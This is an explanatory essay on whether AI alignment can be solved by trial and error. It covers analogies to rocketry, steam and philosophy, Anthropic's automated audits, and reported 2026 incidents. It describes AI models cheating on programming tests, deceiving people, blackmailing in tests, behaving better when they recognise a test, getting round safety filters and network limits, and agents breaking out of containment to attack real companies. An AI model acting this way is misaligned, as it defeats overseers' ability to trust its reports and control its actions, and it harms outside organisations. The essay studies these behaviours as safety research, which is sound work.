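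Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance of a fault after a clean record. It assumes that, before the first step, every possible fault rate is equally likely. After k steps without a fault, the chance of a fault at the next step is 1 ÷ (k + 2). After ten clean steps, that chance is 1 ÷ 12, or about 8%, but the chance of at least one fault in the next five steps is about 31%. A long series of steps can therefore be risky even when a good record makes the next step fairly safe.

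But it isn't clear that AI has been free of faults. In the past two years, developers have met several new kinds of misbehaviour that they failed to anticipate, including blackmail in tests. These don't count if a fault means only a failure that people couldn't correct. There have been none of those, but most models so far were too weak to cause one, so their record is little evidence about models that could.

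Cugnot's vehicle was also a new kind of machine, not a bigger pump. The disagreement with Dickens is partly about whether superintelligence will be a new kind of machine or a bigger version of an existing one. Some changes in AI have already produced new kinds of machine. A chatbot that only writes text can give bad advice, but it can't break into a computer network. Once developers gave models tools and let them act for long periods, new failures became possible. TVW mentions reports of models that broke out of containment during testing and hacked into real companies. These incidents support the idea that a new use brings new faults, but they also show people finding serious faults while they could still respond.

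### Can weaker models teach us enough?

In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that alignment has to work the first time developers run a system capable of takeover, but argued that researchers can learn from experiments before then. They can produce small versions of the expected failures in weak models and try out ways to prevent them, much as engineers test a scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel.

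Weak models have shown many of the failures that theorists predicted, including deception and resistance to shutdown. That is progress, because researchers can now use trial and error on real examples instead of imagined ones. But Hubinger pointed out that most of these failures were easy to catch, and that a fix for them might not work on better-hidden ones. Nobody has a rule for how alignment results in weak models carry over to stronger ones, like the rules engineers use to relate the forces on a small wing in a wind tunnel to those on a large one.

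A second reply, which Leike has emphasised, is that checking work is often easier than doing it. A football fan can tell who won without being able to play, and a mathematician can follow a proof that she could not have found. If this holds for alignment, people could supervise AI systems that are better researchers than they are. Human judgement would also partly make up for the missing benchmark, because people could still score work that they couldn't do themselves.

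How far this holds depends on whether the faults are visible. Wentworth's example was a common type of portable air conditioner, which blows hot air out of the room through a single hose and so draws warm air in from outside. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and rate it highly, because they can only check for faults they have thought of. In AI research, a dishonest assistant could also choose mistakes that reviewers would miss. One check would be to find out why an AI system made its choices, but Grace and colleagues found that 61% of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought users in 2028 were unlikely or very unlikely to be able to know the true reasons.

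Christiano has also argued that capabilities will probably rise gradually. If so, there may be many systems between harmless and unstoppable, and people could learn from the limited failures of each. Most AI researchers seem to expect something like this. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that AI would at some point match people at every task. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty years. The same researchers' forecast for mathematics looks too slow, so these figures are only weak support for a gradual rise.

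Gradual progress also helps only if people use the time. If developers release a stronger model every few months and a proper fix takes two years, they will release several more models before the fix is ready. A smooth rise in ability can also suddenly let a system do something new, just as a slightly better pick can open a lock that resisted all the earlier ones.

### Evidence that would favour each side

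The two sides expect different things from the next few generations of models, although neither can test its claim directly on a system capable of takeover. Trial and error would look much more promising if, several times in a row, developers correctly predicted how often their existing methods would fail on a new model before training it. These predictions would be most informative when models start doing a new kind of work, such as running a business for months, because a missing safeguard is most likely to matter then. Outsiders would also need to find similar failure rates by other means, such as examining the model's internal workings or observing it in real use.

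The argument from the first critical try would gain support if people discovered more failures by accident in models that had passed their tests. It would gain more if, as models became stronger, a growing share of their failures was discovered by the people they harmed rather than by testers. A large, unexpected jump in ability from one model to the next would count against Christiano's hope for gradual progress.

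A more direct test of the claim about checking is to have AI systems of increasing ability hide errors in research papers or computer code, then measure what share of the errors human reviewers find with their usual tools. If reviewers keep finding most of them as the systems improve, Leike's reply becomes stronger. If the share falls steadily, people will eventually lose the ability to supervise AI research, and the trend would give a rough idea of when.

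## Does alignment need progress of the kind made in physics or in philosophy?

Engineers can test a small wing to predict how a large one will behave because they have a theory of how air flows. Yudkowsky thinks alignment has no comparable theory, so people can learn little about much stronger AI systems from tests of today's systems. *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), his fictional dialogue on MIRI's website, is set in a world where people fly aircraft but have never discovered calculus or Newton's laws of motion.

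### Rocketry without mechanics

Beth, one of the two speakers, works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute. Alfonso, the other, doesn't see why her research matters, since he thinks a pilot could point a "spaceplane" at the Moon and steer. Beth answers that a rocket aimed at the Moon won't arrive there, and that steering fins may stop working high above the Earth. People in her world can't explain why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun, so they can't plot a route to the Moon.

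Beth's institute is studying the much simpler problem of how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could land on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, and her colleagues can't solve it. They keep getting stuck on how to turn a changing acceleration into a changing position, which requires calculus. The cannonball problem stands for MIRI's own research, which included simplified questions such as how an AI system could be sure that a successor it designed would behave as intended.

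Beth wants mathematics to get the plan past "an approximately 0% chance of success", though she doesn't expect it to guarantee a successful launch. She thinks a plan that merely sounds plausible has roughly no chance of reaching the Moon, while one that seems solid and well understood might deserve 85% confidence in the best conditions. Simplified models also let people find each other's mistakes, which is hard when designers describe their rockets vaguely and can answer any objection by saying their rocket won't do that.

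The dialogue explains Yudkowsky's view but isn't evidence for it. Readers already know that Beth is right about rockets, and Yudkowsky gives them no separate reason to think alignment is in the same state. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, saying that a later book he co-wrote relies on parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. They have a stake in the argument, since their critics say their own work on AI will destroy the world.

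Rocketry also needed much more than mechanics. According to *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, many of the other problems were at least as difficult as the theory. Newton published his laws in 1687, and all of the 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years that Dearnaley counts for rocketry came more than two centuries later. If alignment still lacks a theory as basic as Newton's, most of the work might remain even after someone finds one.

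Yudkowsky's story leaves out what happens when a launch fails. People in Beth's world could fire rockets, see where they went and learn the laws of motion from the misses. A missing theory is most dangerous when a failure can't be undone, so the rocket analogy is much weaker without the argument that alignment must work on the first critical try.

### Alchemy and steam

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put the two arguments together in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter called "An Alchemy, Not a Science". On a companion page, *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they compare AI companies with OceanGate, which took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fibre submersible. OceanGate fitted the hull with sensors to warn of damage. After passengers heard a loud bang in July 2022, the readings showed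 a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company knew this was an emergency, and in June 2023 the vessel imploded, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in the same position, because they can measure worrying behaviour but have no theory of what the measurements mean.

They also argue that having several plans for alignment is not very reassuring. If alchemists in the year 1100 had proposed half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, every plan would have failed. Likewise, doctors who believed in the four humours could not have cured rabies. But people have sometimes solved a problem like this before they understood it. Louis Pasteur gave a patient a rabies vaccine in 1885, before anyone had identified a virus. He had tested the vaccine on dogs first, though, and could accept some of them dying.

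Machine learning had already been accused of alchemy in December 2017, when the researcher Ali Rahimi told a leading conference that people in the field used methods without understanding why they worked. As Synced (2017) reported, LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, called the analogy "insulting" and "wrong" the next day. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He wrote that theorists prefer simple subjects and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He added that insisting on theory had already done harm. Although neural networks worked well in practice, researchers had abandoned them for over ten years, partly because nobody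 could prove that training would settle on a good answer.

The history of steam only partly supports him. University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat* describes engines and the science of heat developing together from the seventeenth century, with neither on a firm footing until after 1850. James Watt, whose separate condenser greatly reduced wasted heat, did his own experiments on heat and discussed them with Joseph Black, a pioneer of the subject. People had been using steam engines for more than a century by 1824, when Sadi Carnot published a very general theory of how efficient heat engines can be. *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics* (Norton, 2022) credits his book with founding thermodynamics. Carnot wrongly believed that as much heat left an engine as entered it, but he still found that every engine's efficiency has a limit.

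VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* reports another objection, from a researcher named Gilbert. He says the engineers in LeCun's examples could build on natural science, whereas deep learning began with a loose comparison to the brain and no clear understanding of intelligence.

In LeCun's examples, anyone could see whether a steam pump raised water or a telescope showed the Moon more clearly, so builders could improve these devices without knowing why they worked. It is much harder to see whether an AI system is trying to do what its developers intend. Developers can probably learn to fix misbehaviour that people can observe and survive before they have a theory of it. But for a system much stronger than any before it, researchers would need a theory to predict behaviour they can't safely test.

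### Is alignment still pre-paradigmatic?

How soon such a theory might arrive depends partly on what stage the field has reached. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that scientists usually work within a "paradigm", a shared framework of concepts, methods and standards. Jang explains in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* how results that don't fit the paradigm build up until the field enters a crisis, and a new paradigm eventually replaces the old one. A field is "pre-paradigmatic" if its members don't yet share such a framework.

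Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations, notes on its page *Pre-paradigmatic* that people often use that term for alignment as a whole. Alignment researchers broadly agree on some of the problems but lack an agreed set of methods for solving them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much of the technical agenda to the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed five problems, including reward hacking and scalable oversight.

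Interpretability is the most plausible exception. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs, has had a paradigm for years. In what he calls the first wave, researchers tried to explain single neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the second, they assumed that a network spreads each concept across many neurons, and they used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts. Sharkey thinks the second wave is now in crisis and that a third may be about to begin.

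The crisis arose partly because methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. It also reports that different teams that mapped the same model got different results. Having a paradigm doesn't guarantee quick progress. Adam Shai replied to Sharkey that interpretability had borrowed its paradigm from the computational study of brains, which has proved very hard despite many years of work.

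The field may also be missing a basic concept. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* describes hypothetical researchers studying a quantity that rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix. Using the vocabulary of interpretability, they conclude that the quantity must have several unrelated meanings. A physicist would recognise it as entropy, a single concept that covers both cases. Without that concept, researchers could collect accurate measurements for years and still describe them badly.

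Even interpretability seems less settled than Sharkey's title implies. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey published in November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues write that the field's scope and standards "are still evolving". They identify six research orientations with different goals and assumptions. One aims at a complete account of how a model works, another judges methods by whether they help with specific safety tasks, and a third studies how a model's abilities form during training. They also propose a common framework for evaluating claims about a model's inner workings, which suggests that researchers don't yet share one.

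The study of how language models generalise is a newer candidate for a shared research programme. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment requires understanding how training data shapes a model's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. In response to the objection that this is too complicated to understand, the paper cites the meaningful structure that sparse autoencoders have already found in large models. It also suggests that larger models may be easier to interpret, because they may learn simpler representations. But it accepts that the level of understanding needed for safety may not be achievable.

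Researchers in interpretability and generalisation now study the same kinds of model with many of the same tools, and can build on or criticise each other's experiments. In that sense they share a research programme, but they don't share a standard of success. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when researchers pursue both understanding and useful results, they end up favouring useful results because those are easier to score. Alignment as a whole is further from having a paradigm, since researchers in interpretability and generalisation have little in common with those who study agent foundations.

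Agreement among researchers would not necessarily be a good sign either. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that high stakes can encourage researchers to agree before the evidence justifies it. It proposes judging theories by their safety margin under worst-case uncertainty, as well as by Kuhn's usual criteria, such as accuracy, simplicity and scope. A theory that explains nearly every experiment could still be a poor guide to alignment if its rare errors are fatal.

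Even if a good theory is possible, it may come too late. In 2023 Aschenbrenner compared mechanistic interpretability to trying to secure a nuclear reactor by doing particle collider research when someone will switch the reactor on in two hours. He welcomed the work, especially in case there turns out to be more time, but doubted that it was on track.

### Philosophy is a less encouraging comparison

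Physicists disagree about open questions, but they have a large body of theory and measurement that nobody seriously disputes. Philosophers have much less of this. Chalmers (2015), in *Why isn't there more progress in philosophy?*, grants that philosophy has made some progress but argues that there has been less than we would like. He measures progress by whether experts converge on the truth about the big questions, and claims that they have not converged to a large extent.

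His evidence includes a 2009 survey, described in The Philosophers' Magazine's *David Chalmers, argument junkie*, in which he and David Bourget asked professional philosophers about thirty major questions. 56% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, and 28% towards the opposing view. 56% also favoured physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, and 27% rejected it. In physics, so much disagreement about a basic question would be a sign that nobody had settled it.

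Convergence is an imperfect measure of progress, because experts can agree on something false. Philosophy Now's *The P Word* notes that most philosophers accept physicalism, but Chalmers thinks it is probably wrong. The measure can also understate progress. Oxford University Press' *Philosophy* (2018) points out that philosophers disagree even about whether philosophy makes progress. Its subtitle, "Eternal topics, evolving questions", suggests one reason: people may settle one question about the mind or morality and then ask a different one under the same heading. Some settled questions also become part of a science, so the ones left in philosophy are unusually hard, like the famous conjectures in mathematics.

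Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, thinks alignment depends on some of these questions. His *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* begins its list with decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. Philosophers have not settled this either. Newcomb's problem, for example, is a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice. In the 2009 survey, 31% of respondents favoured one answer, 21% favoured the other, and the rest favoured neither.

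Dai's larger worry is that we don't know how people make philosophical progress. He calls the study of this question "metaphilosophy". Mathematicians can check each step of a proof that an AI system proposes, and engineers can run an engine it designs. Nobody has a comparable test for an answer about which beings are conscious. Developers could train the system on human ratings, but this might reward persuasive arguments whether or not they are sound. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses whether AI's philosophical ability will therefore fall dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science.

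People may be unable to undo a philosophical mistake once powerful AI systems have acted on it, whereas a government can usually repeal a bad economic policy. Suppose an AI system offers to move everyone's mind into a computer, promising a better life, and people accept because its arguments sound convincing. If the copies are not conscious, nobody will be left to reverse the decision.

Dai admits that his specific reasons for expecting AI to be bad at philosophy are not very strong. He relies more on the lack of any good reason to be confident that it will do well. In his post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he asks why so few people work on metaphilosophy. One reply is that the concept is hopelessly broad, because anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem eventually reaches it. There may also be no correct way to do philosophy, which would make it harder to hand the work to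 AI, since people would first have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this situation "philosophy with a deadline". He drew a more practical conclusion than Dai, suggesting that people could leave some of the eternal questions to more capable successors and concentrate on making sure that they have competent ones.

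### Can the philosophical questions wait?

One way to postpone the philosophical questions is to build correctable systems, which people can retrain, shut down or give new aims. Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment allows for this because it doesn't require AI systems to share human values. A drug company could use a correctable system to design medicines without knowing whether there are objective moral facts. If its managers later decided that they had given the system the wrong aim, they could change the aim.

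But correctability also raises philosophical questions. A system that never resists correction could still influence its users until they ask only for the corrections it would choose. To rule this out, developers have to decide when influence becomes manipulation. They probably don't need a complete theory of manipulation, just as courts can recognise fraud without a complete theory of fraud. The boundary would be harder to draw for a system that argues much better than the people it is talking to.

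Philosophical ability may also conflict with obedience, because an AI system that reasons well about ethics may come to doubt the values its developers gave it. A commenter replying to *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* suggested dividing the work between systems. Some would do philosophical research without acting on their conclusions, and others would follow instructions without attempting philosophy. People or institutions could decide what to do with the results, helped by strategic systems that act on their behalf. The commenter was unsure whether some form of the conflict would remain.

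Developers may also be able to agree on what an AI should do without agreeing on which ethical theory is true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour a parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty. In a moral parliament, each ethical theory gets seats according to how plausible people find it, and the theories' representatives bargain over what to do. For example, if a theory with 60% of the seats gives animals little weight and one with 40% gives them a great deal, their representatives could agree on a policy that protects animals while giving up little that the majority values. People would still have to choose who allocates the seats and what the voting rules are, but societies already choose voting rules without agreeing on ethics.

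This kind of settlement would need regular revision. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares alignment to geopolitical stability, which nobody expects a single paper to solve. A commenter on that essay worries less about whether a solution is possible than about AI companies treating alignment purely as a machine learning problem, and gives a 70% chance that this assumption is false.

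### Why alignment borrows its methods

In 2021, Adam Shimi, who has studied how alignment researchers produce knowledge, compared their task to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet. Nobody can collect data on such a disease or try drugs on patients. Scientists normally test theories against the world, while engineers try something, see how it fails and try again. Shimi argued that neither method works in its usual way on an AI system that nobody has built, so researchers also have to borrow from other fields, including philosophy and theoretical computer science.

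One of his examples is instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give a system reasons to seek power. Researchers can't test this on a superintelligence, and they don't know what goal it would have. Computer scientists had a similar difficulty with the simplex algorithm, which finds the best plan under a set of limits. It usually runs fast but takes impractically long in the worst case. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that the bad cases are so rare that small random changes usually make them easy. Alignment researchers similarly argue that goals which don't encourage power-seeking are rare and easy to miss. The comparison also suggests how the argument could fail, since developers may deliberately aim for one of the harmless goals.

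Another of Shimi's examples borrows from the way computer scientists prove that a problem is hard. If it is hard to give an AI system a good measure of fixed values, it should be at least as hard when the values change, just as someone who can't run 5 km can't run a marathon. Shimi presents this as a way to focus the debate, because people can still dispute whether changing values make the problem harder.

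Researchers rely on these indirect methods less than they did in 2021, now that they can experiment on real failures in language models. But they still need them to extend what they learn from models they can study to systems that nobody can safely test.

### Which parts could move at which pace?

An earlier MIRI essay that uses a rocket analogy, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, divides a Moon mission into getting off the ground safely, choosing where to land and working out how to get there. For AI, choosing the destination is partly moral philosophy, while working out how to get there is a technical problem. Dividing alignment into smaller parts gives a rough idea of which field each part resembles.

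| Part of the problem | Closest field | What is likely to set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping misbehaviour that testers can reproduce | Engineering and machine learning | How quickly developers find new faults and retrain models |
| Understanding models' inner workings and how they generalise | Experimental physics or neuroscience | Whether researchers find the right concepts and agree on what counts as an explanation |
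| Supervising work that people can't fully check | Machine learning and theoretical computer science | Whether people can measure how many errors they miss |
| Showing that a method will work on a much stronger system | Mathematics and theoretical physics | New ideas, some of which may have to wait for earlier ones |
| Choosing what powerful AI should ultimately aim for | Philosophy, or politics if workable agreement is enough | Whether the choice can wait, and whether people can revise it |

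Supervision is the hardest part of alignment to classify. It could advance as quickly as other areas of machine learning if tests that use deliberately planted errors prove reliable. But if the errors that matter are ones nobody would think to plant, supervision becomes more like the problem of predicting what a stronger system will do.

If a solution needs all five parts, finishing the easy ones sooner won't bring it forward, because it still has to wait for the slowest. Correctable systems would therefore be especially valuable, since they could let developers settle the question of ultimate aims later. Predicting how a much stronger system will behave is harder to postpone. Developers could do without a general theory only if each new model were similar enough to the last for ordinary tests to remain a good guide.

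## What has the effort so far achieved?

Alignment improved quickly during 2025, as measured by the ordinary tests that developers run on each new model. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls that he was "pretty nervous" earlier that year. Developers had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, and some theorists had predicted that this could turn language models into deceptive agents with goals of their own. Among the first models trained this way, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o1 and o3 often deceived people, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates. Leike wrote a memo about these worries to his colleagues at Anthropic, and now says that the memo "didn't age well".

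Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Opus 4.5 in November, and each scored better than the last in automated audits. Leike reports that OpenAI's and Google's models also improved around that time, and that GPT-5.2 was about as well aligned as Opus 4.5. Users' impressions and older tests with fixed questions also suggested improvement. Blackmail nearly disappeared after Anthropic added some fairly simple training data, which is the clearest case of a specific change producing a specific result. Leike adds that behaviour this easy to improve is also easy to make worse, so someone with access to the training could produce a malicious Claude without much trouble.

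### How an automated audit works

Anthropic publishes a long report, called a system card, with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes how the company now runs the audit:

1. Staff keep a list of about 1,600 scenarios, most of them written by hand. They range from routine work to attempts at misuse and opportunities to undermine Anthropic's safety research.
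2. An "investigator" model works through the list twice, which makes about 3,200 sessions. It plays the part of the user, sets the instructions, and can rewind a conversation to try another approach.
3. In some sessions the model under test uses a real computer that Anthropic has isolated, sometimes with copies of the company's own code on it.
4. A separate "judge" model reads each session and scores it on several dozen kinds of behaviour.
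5. Anthropic averages the scores and compares them with those of other models.

The judge scores nearly every session for every behaviour, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. The averages therefore depend heavily on which scenarios are included, and Anthropic says they are mainly useful for comparing models. A better score means a model behaved better than its predecessor in the same situations. Nobody can convert it into the rate of misbehaviour in real use, or into a figure like Dearnaley's "10% done".

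Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the models it tests. For Opus 5, it used versions of its own models as investigators and as the judge, so any blind spot the models share could go unnoticed at every stage. The company takes some precautions, such as keeping most of the audit's scenarios and prompts out of training, and the UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests. Anthropic also asked another of its models, Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the draft honest but noted that the audit had hardly covered situations where several AI agents work together.

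*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, an outside critique of the card for the previous Opus model, reaches a similar verdict. It praises Anthropic's openness about the limits of its methods but argues that some of the card's reassuring conclusions depend on comparisons or tests that the company's own findings put in doubt.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could improve its score without becoming any better aligned. Suppose that it recognises a share p of the tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in a share m of the rest:

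misbehaviour that testers see = (1 − p) × m

If m stayed at 10% while p rose from 20% to 60% (invented numbers), testers would see misbehaviour fall from 8% to 4% and might report that they had halved it.

Leike's main evidence against this explanation comes from Opus 4.5. His colleagues found that one set of training data was making the model much more likely to suspect it was being tested, and they removed it. The finished model suspected tests less often but also misbehaved less in them, so its underlying misalignment must have fallen too. Leike says he cannot vouch for other companies' models on this point.

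In a more direct experiment, Anthropic suppressed the activity inside Claude Opus 4.6 that goes with recognising a test, then repeated the audit. According to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the businesses that deploy the model. Mowshowitz agreed that the effect was too small to spoil the results "yet".

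The difficulty is measuring p. Opus 5 mentioned suspecting a test less often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic does not know why. But when researchers examined its internal activity, they found cases where it appeared to be considering how its answer would be graded without saying so. Counting only written suspicions misses these cases. Anthropic still thinks they are unlikely to have undermined its overall conclusions.

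Records of real work are a useful check because real tasks are less likely to look like tests to a model. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5, along with some test sessions, and found that fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses included an attempt to get round a safety filter or a network restriction. These attempts were aimed at finishing the assigned task, and the company found no sign of an independent goal. Even at that rate, ten million responses could include up to a thousand attempts, and the rate excludes any that the monitoring failed to detect.

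### Which difficulties have not yet appeared

Leike says that alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what models do. Once they can't, improving a model would be like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. His team made little progress in 2025 on tasks without clear right answers, and it doesn't know why. Its best guess is that extra reasoning didn't help on the tasks with known answers that it needed for its experiments. If so, the cause may be a shortage of suitable tasks more than a fault in the methods.

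Hubinger is more specific about what remains. In a talk in early 2024, he described three ways training could produce a misaligned model and roughly estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic. He returned to them in his November 2025 essay and added the problem of overseeing systems smarter than people.

| Difficulty | Has it appeared? | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
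| Overseeing systems smarter than people | No | No figure |
| Pretraining alone produces a misaligned model | No, despite much larger models | 5–10% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | Yes, in forms that are easy to detect | 10–15% |
| Long-term tasks produce an agent that hides its goals | Hardly at all | 20–25% |

Hubinger cut the figure for pretraining to 1–5% and gave no new figures for the other two. His original estimates add up to 35–50%, though this sum is crude because the dangers may overlap, and later evidence has lowered it by four or five percentage points. So he can consider present models well aligned and still think most of the danger remains. These are one person's guesses, but they show how a large improvement in behaviour can justify only a small change in the estimated risk.

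His point about characters explains why the end of blackmail may be weak evidence. A language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of character, including the scheming computers of science fiction, which do easily spotted things like blackmail. A weak model is bad at imitating a superintelligence, so training tends to select cruder characters. Hubinger expects that a stronger model could play a subtler character, which could hide its aims much better.

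Hubinger worries most about training models on long-term tasks, such as running a business. With enough of this training, a model may become an agent that pursues its own goals over long periods. Such an agent would have a reason to behave well during training, so that nobody changes those goals. Developers would then see nothing to correct, and the goals could drift in any direction. Hubinger thought companies were clearly moving towards this kind of training.

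### Who has changed their mind

Alignment researchers surveyed in 2024 generally disagreed that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, reports the answers of about 125 people, nearly all of whom responded to a post on the forum LessWrong. Only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more. The respondents were most keen on testing models and on interpretability, and less keen on having AI solve the problem. The survey's organisers work at AE Studio, which pursues neglected approaches to alignment, so the results favoured their own work.

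The more hopeful people in Transformer's report from early 2026 had mostly changed their minds because of how models turned out. Dalrymple found models better aligned than he had expected, which also made him more hopeful about using weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones. Garriga-Alonso cited how well models grasp human values from pretraining. Greenblatt, an informed sceptic, thought that basic methods of supervising AI on hard tasks had worked better than he expected, even though researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped. This is some evidence that the problem is more tractable than he had predicted.

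Greenblatt still expects many methods to fail once models are far more capable than people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks problems are particularly likely as AI systems overtake people, because the systems will have many more ways to act, including ways to deceive. He has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks society accepts from nuclear reactors.

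Transformer quotes only a few prominent people, so its report can't show how far opinion has moved across the field. But those people disagree less than the range of their forecasts suggests. They accept that present models behave better than many researchers had feared, though the cautious ones think this is weak evidence of how models far more capable than people will behave.

### The incidents of 2026

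Several months after Leike's essay, AI agents caused serious incidents outside the companies that made them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents that it believed were isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

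This was a failure of alignment as defined so far, because the agents did something that their developer plainly had not intended. It does not fit the worst fears, though, because the agents were apparently trying to understand a test better, and investigators could later work out why they had acted by reading their messages. Hubinger would probably count this as one of the easier kinds of misalignment, but the incident shows that the easier kinds can do real damage when nobody is reading the messages at the time. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, which had ended on 13 July. Hugging Face had already made the attack public on 16 July.

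The incident also exposed a gap in the evidence from audits. A model can do well in thousands of separate sessions but behave differently when hundreds of copies pass ideas to one another. Mythos 5's review of Anthropic's July assessment had noted this omission, and Anthropic said it planned to cover such situations in future.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The people who set up the tests were partly at fault. Six days before the disclosure, Anthropic's card for Opus 5 had still rated the risk from misalignment in the company's models as very low.

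OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn is harder to interpret. Besides the deception that the company's tests had found, the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it, as Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). This was partly a success for alignment research, because the tests caught the problem and the company held back the model. But it also suggests that simple training can't reliably fix whatever tests find, since OpenAI could otherwise have fixed the model and released it on time. OpenAI had one of the best-aligned models in Leike's comparison in January, so a developer that does well with one model can't count on doing as well with a stronger one.

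### Better scores, higher risk

Anthropic's own risk ratings worsened over the same period. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which METR reviewed externally, examined whether Claude Opus 4 might take harmful actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic changed the rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and kept the new rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

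| Date | Model | Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Low |

Opus 5.5 has the best audit scores of any model so far, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). By then, Anthropic had extended its tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents. Outside groups, including METR, also tested the model before release.

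Alignment scores and risk can rise together because risk also depends on what a model can do and how much people trust it with. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the last one, but four times as many of its actions could do serious harm, the expected number of serious lapses doubles. Scores and risk can also fall together. When a safety filter flags certain requests to Anthropic's Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers them instead. Anthropic says this makes the combined system slightly less aligned on some measures, because Opus 4.8 has worse scores, but believes the system is safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable.

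Another cause of the change from "very low" to "low", according to Anthropic, was greater uncertainty after the disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking tests. So the company concluded that it had been too sure of its earlier models, but not necessarily that its newest ones were worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists some ways the new rating could also be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

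### How much of the improvement comes from safety research?

A safety score can also rise simply because models have become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this happens. It combined 26 chat models' results on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, into one capability score per model, using the weighted average that best separates the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. The paper then measured how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and one near zero means they are unrelated.

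The study covered two common benchmarks for alignment with human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. In MT-Bench, an AI system grades the answers to 80 questions by standards meant to match what people prefer.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power used in training |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
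| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

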